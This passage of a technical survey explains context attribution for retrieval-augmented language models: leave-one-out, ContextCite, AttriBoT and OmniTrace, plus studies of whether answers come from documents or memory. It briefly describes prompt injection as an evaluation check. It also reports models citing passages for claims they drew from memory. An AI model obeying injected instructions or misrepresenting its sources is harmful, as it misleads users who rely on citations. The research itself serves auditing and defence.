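Validity doesn't guarantee agreement either. In the a, b and c example, integrated gradients give a score of 0.3 if the formula is linear in each input, but removing a alone changes nothing. Training on masked inputs wouldn't fix this as long as the model can still use b in place of a.

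It might even make such cases more common. A model that has learned to cope with missing words can often infer them from the context, so removing a word measures only what that word adds to the rest, much as the observational value function does.

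## Which documents a language model's answer came from

Many systems answer questions by retrieving documents and adding them to a language model's prompt, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. *Context attribution* scores each document, paragraph or sentence in the prompt by how much it contributed to the answer. Most methods remove sources and measure how much less likely the answer becomes.

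### Leave-one-out for a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If R is the response, Q the question and C the full set of sources, the leave-one-out score of source i is

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without i).

R, the original answer, is the same in both terms. After the source is removed, a program computes how likely the model would have been to give R, without having it write a new answer. The score therefore needs no label and can explain wrong answers too. A score of 2.3 means that the source made the answer ten times as likely.

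The d + 1 runs for d sources can take far more computation than writing the answer did. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts. The model processes text from left to right, so it can reuse its work on everything before the removed source. The program can also remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. Finally, a smaller model can score the response that the large model wrote. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several Wikipedia pages, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a related 70-billion-parameter model. Together, the shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times as fast. However, a small model probably stores fewer facts, so it may depend on a document that the large one does not need.

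Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their method weakens tokens gradually instead of deleting them. Gradients give the first-order effect of every token at once, and runs in random directions estimate the higher-order effects. The method needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε runs to estimate all the scores with an error proportional to ε, and Liaw and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. The guarantee assumes that the higher-order effects shrink quickly. Tests on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, were consistent with this assumption.

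### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced the term "context attribution". Their method works in four steps:

1. Keep or remove each source at random, with equal probability.
2. Compute the probability p of the original response given the remaining sources, and convert it to log[p/(1 − p)].
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Use Lasso to fit a linear formula that predicts the converted value from which sources are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

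This is essentially LIME with equal weights for all the altered copies. The conversion helps because a linear formula can produce values below 0 or above 1, which a probability can't take. A statement usually depends on only a few sources, so Lasso's many zero coefficients suit the task and a small number of runs is enough. In one example, 32 runs gave a good fit for a context of 98 sentences.

On three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Like ContextCite, these tests removed sources and measured the probability of the response, so they favour methods that work this way. A more independent check used *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document to control the model's response. When an attack succeeds, the injected text is known to have caused the response, and ContextCite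 gave that text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

The method can still fail when sources repeat information, as leave-one-out does. If six sources contain the same fact, random removal takes out all six in only one of every 64 runs on average. With 32 runs, there is a 60% chance that every run includes the fact.

ContextCite can also attribute one sentence of a response to its sources, using the probability of that sentence given the response so far. This can hide a document's indirect contribution. Suppose a model writes that someone was born in 1990, and then that he is 34 years old. The document with the birth year may get no credit for the age, because the age follows from the previous sentence.

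### The model's answer and the reference answer

Some studies score the correct answer, often called the *reference answer*, instead of the one the model wrote. This is like scoring the true class instead of the predicted class, and the choice matters when the model is wrong.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. Document A gives the opening year, 1932. Document B gives the year construction began, 1923, and the model wrongly answers "1923".

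| Documents present | Probability of "1932" (correct) | Probability of "1923" (the model's answer) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B only | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| A only | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| **Leave-one-out score of A** | 2.30 | 0 |
| **Leave-one-out score of B** | −0.92 | 1.79 |

Document A strongly supports the correct answer, "1932", but contributes nothing to the model's answer, "1923". Removing A shifts probability from "1932" to answers other than "1923", such as "I don't know". A reader who wants to know where "1923" came from needs the last column. Scores for the reference answer require a label and show which documents would have helped the model answer correctly.

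Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, score the reference answer. They took existing English questions that require two documents, and used a language model to translate the questions and documents into four other languages, so that a question's two documents could be in different languages. For example, an English document identifies Shirley Temple as the actress who played a certain role, and a French one gives the government position she held. When they asked for the first step separately, the model Gemma-3-27B often got it wrong. For questions in Chinese with documents in other languages, it failed this step on about a third of the questions it had answered correctly overall.

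To test whether the model had used the first document anyway, they removed tokens and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They added up the scores within each document, converted the two totals to shares and averaged the shares over all questions. The first document got at least a third of the attribution. Its share was usually higher when the model had failed the intermediate step than when it had succeeded.

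Using the reference answer does little harm here, because Meng and colleagues compared only cases in which the final answer was correct. However, the average counts every question equally, however small the effects were. The first document's importance is also unsurprising, since they had already discarded every question that the models could answer without both documents. The comparison between the two groups is more informative. If they applied the same method to questions that the model got wrong, the shares would describe the reference answer instead of the one the model gave.

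### Support, effect and use

A citation next to a claim can mean several things:

| Property of the document | How to test it | Why a cited document may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the claim | Check whether the claim follows from the document | The model misread the document |
| It changes the answer's probability | Remove it and score the same answer again | Another document, or the model's memory, supplies the same fact |
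| The model drew on it instead of on memory | Change the fact in the document and ask again | The model repeated what it had learned in training |

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when a retrieved document overlaps with the training data, a model can write text that agrees with the document while drawing only on memory, the knowledge that training has stored in its parameters. The output looks the same as when the model uses the document.

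A document that a model misreads can affect the answer without supporting it. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues note, this makes removal scores useful for finding the cause of an error. A document that clearly states a fact can also get a score near zero if the model can produce that fact without it.

### Changing a fact in the documents

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models had drawn on their documents or on memory. They looked for a number, typically a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They then replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They classified the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

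For example, they changed the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952 in the passages. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1977 and cited three of the altered passages. But when the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model answered 1967.

The main experiment tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of their claims came from memory, and among the Qwen models, the largest had the highest rate. The four models with 3 billion or more parameters attached citations to at least 89% of these claims, about as often as to claims from the context.

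The rates depend on how far the false number is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, memory accounted for 4.6% of claims when the false year was off by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% when it was off by 18 to 40, and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting an absurd date may be reasonable, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence. They also found that an earlier version of the test had left the true year visible in some passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

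They then checked whether attribution scores could identify the claims from memory without a second answer. These are the AUROC values, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Method | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, highest passage score | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.557 | 0.541 | 0.656 | 0.616 |
| Remove all passages, score the sentence | 0.717 | 0.751 | 0.701 | 0.619 | 0.739 | 0.665 |
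| Remove all passages, score only the number | 0.855 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.721 | 0.748 | 0.695 |
| Check whether a passage supports the claim | 0.553 | 0.452 | 0.505 | 0.526 | 0.506 | 0.540 |

ContextCite, tested only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.507 with 64 random removals per claim. Its 95% interval was 0.413 to 0.605, so it did no better than guessing. The smallest Qwen model had only six claims from memory, so its results are unreliable.

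Abbas and colleagues conclude that checking for support can't reveal this problem because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary documents, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it, because the altered passages contradicted the remembered answers. A careful checker should have detected the contradictions, but on Qwen2.5-7B the checking model gave claims from memory a higher average support score (0.329) than claims from the context (0.214). It failed partly because it misses changed numbers.

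### Whether deletion answers a different question

Abbas and colleagues suggest that leave-one-out did poorly because removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer at once, instead of making the model choose between two. If other passages or the model's memory can supply the same number, the probability of that number hardly falls, whichever source the model used.

Their counts support part of this. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number for 29 of the 35 claims that came from memory, but also for 191 of the 390 that came from the context. In those 191 cases the model knew the answer, yet it switched to the false number when the passages contained it. Knowing exactly which numbers the model could produce by itself would identify the claims from memory with an AUROC of only about 0.67, because the model often follows a document it doesn't need, even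 when the two conflict.

But deletion alone can't explain the low scores, because the third row of the table also uses deletion. It applies the leave-one-out formula with all the passages as one source and the disputed number as the whole response. This raises the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.541 to 0.721. Removing all the passages at once helps because no other passage is left to supply the same information. Scoring only the number helps because a sentence has about a dozen tokens, and the others provide little evidence of where the number came from.

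Another experiment, by Abbas and colleagues, counts against the explanation that the problem is deletion not making the model choose. If that were the problem, edits that shift support towards a competing answer should work better. The one informative kind of edit that didn't repeat the original test got an AUROC of 0.656, below the 0.663 and 0.672 of two control edits.

Leave-one-out correctly measures the change in the answer's probability, but it is a poor way to tell whether a claim came from context or memory. Even the best detector was too inaccurate to be useful, because at most 45% of the claims it flagged as coming from memory actually did.

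### Teaching a model the documents

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) controlled what the model knew by training it further on a set of cybersecurity texts. They then asked it 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six segments of context, three from those texts and three from texts left out of this training.

They distinguish what a segment's text contributes from what the knowledge in it contributes. If the model has already learned that knowledge, removing the text may change nothing. They argue that a faithful method should still rank the segments the same way before and after the extra training.

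The rankings changed a lot. Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM (a method for long contexts) on three models. Agreement between the two rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top segments. Two random orders of six segments would average about 0.32.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the scores are for. A trained model may no longer need a segment, in which case a score that is faithful to the model should fall. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM did shift downwards after training. But agreement so close to chance could also mean that the rankings were already unstable. Training another copy on unrelated texts would help to separate these explanations.

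Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess which segments came from the training texts, assuming that the model had already memorized any relevant segment with a low score. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is further evidence that a low score doesn't distinguish an irrelevant document from one the model already knows.

Their other measures use the accuracy of the model's answers instead of the response's probability. One measures how much of the accuracy gained from the context remains when the model sees only the top segments. Another measures how much of that gain is lost when those segments are removed. For Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three segments preserved the whole gain, but removing them lost only 44% of it, so the other three segments contained much of the same information. Like other label-based tests, these measures would penalise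 a method for finding the document that led to a wrong answer.

A model's internal activity may distinguish memory from context better than its output does. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built examples in which only one source was available. They removed a name from the passage if the model knew it and left it in if the model didn't. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity distinguished the two cases with an F1 score of up to 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some of this but not most of it. The examples leave out the hardest case, in which the document and the model's memory agree, as they often do in ordinary retrieval.

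### Text, images, sound and video

Removal is especially compute-intensive for recordings, because leave-one-out needs a run for every second. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra runs by reading the attention weights while the model writes its answer. It averages the attention over the last third of the model's layers, then adds up how much each sentence of the answer gives to a passage, an image or one second of sound or video. The sum matters for video because one second covers hundreds of positions, which together can get a lot of attention even if no single position stands out.

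To test the scores, they hid the top-scoring parts of the input behind black frames, silence or blank tokens, and computed the probability of the original response again. *Lift* is how much more the log-probability per token fell than when they hid the same number of random parts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with 20% of each recording or two of 15 document extracts hidden:

| Method | Extra runs (video, audio, documents) | Lift, video | Lift, audio | Lift, documents with images |
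|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the answer | 0, 0, 0 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.216 |
| The model's own citations | 1, 1, 1 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.184 |
| Leave-one-out | 41, 17, 16 | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.368 |
| ContextCite | 33, 28, 33 | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.389 |
| OmniTrace | 0, 0, 0 | 0.016 | 0.077 | 0.351 |

OmniTrace achieved 77% to 96% of leave-one-out's lift with no extra runs. All the effects on video were small, probably because neighbouring seconds show much the same thing.

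The model's own citations were unreliable. Of the 120 audio responses that cited a time span, 32 repeated the example from the instructions. Asking for citations also lowered accuracy on the video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%, so the request changed the behaviour that the citations were supposed to explain.

OmniTrace worked less well on some other inputs. With another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, its lift on documents was only 0.105, about a quarter of what the removal methods achieved. Reweighting the parts of the attention using data from removals raised the lift to 0.432. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, OmniTrace's scores also correlated with the size of the extract at 0.51, compared with 0.09 for leave-one-out.

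The ranking of methods changed when Yan and colleagues compared the scores with evidence people had marked. On documents, OmniTrace had an AUROC of 0.829, ahead of ContextCite (0.743) and leave-one-out (0.721), although those two removal methods had a higher lift. People mark the evidence for the correct answer, while the scores explain the response the model wrote, and only 23.8% of this model's document answers were fully correct. People had marked OmniTrace's top extract in 70% of all cases and in 90% of those with a correct answer. When the answer was wrong, a mismatch could mean that the attribution failed or that the model had used the wrong extract.
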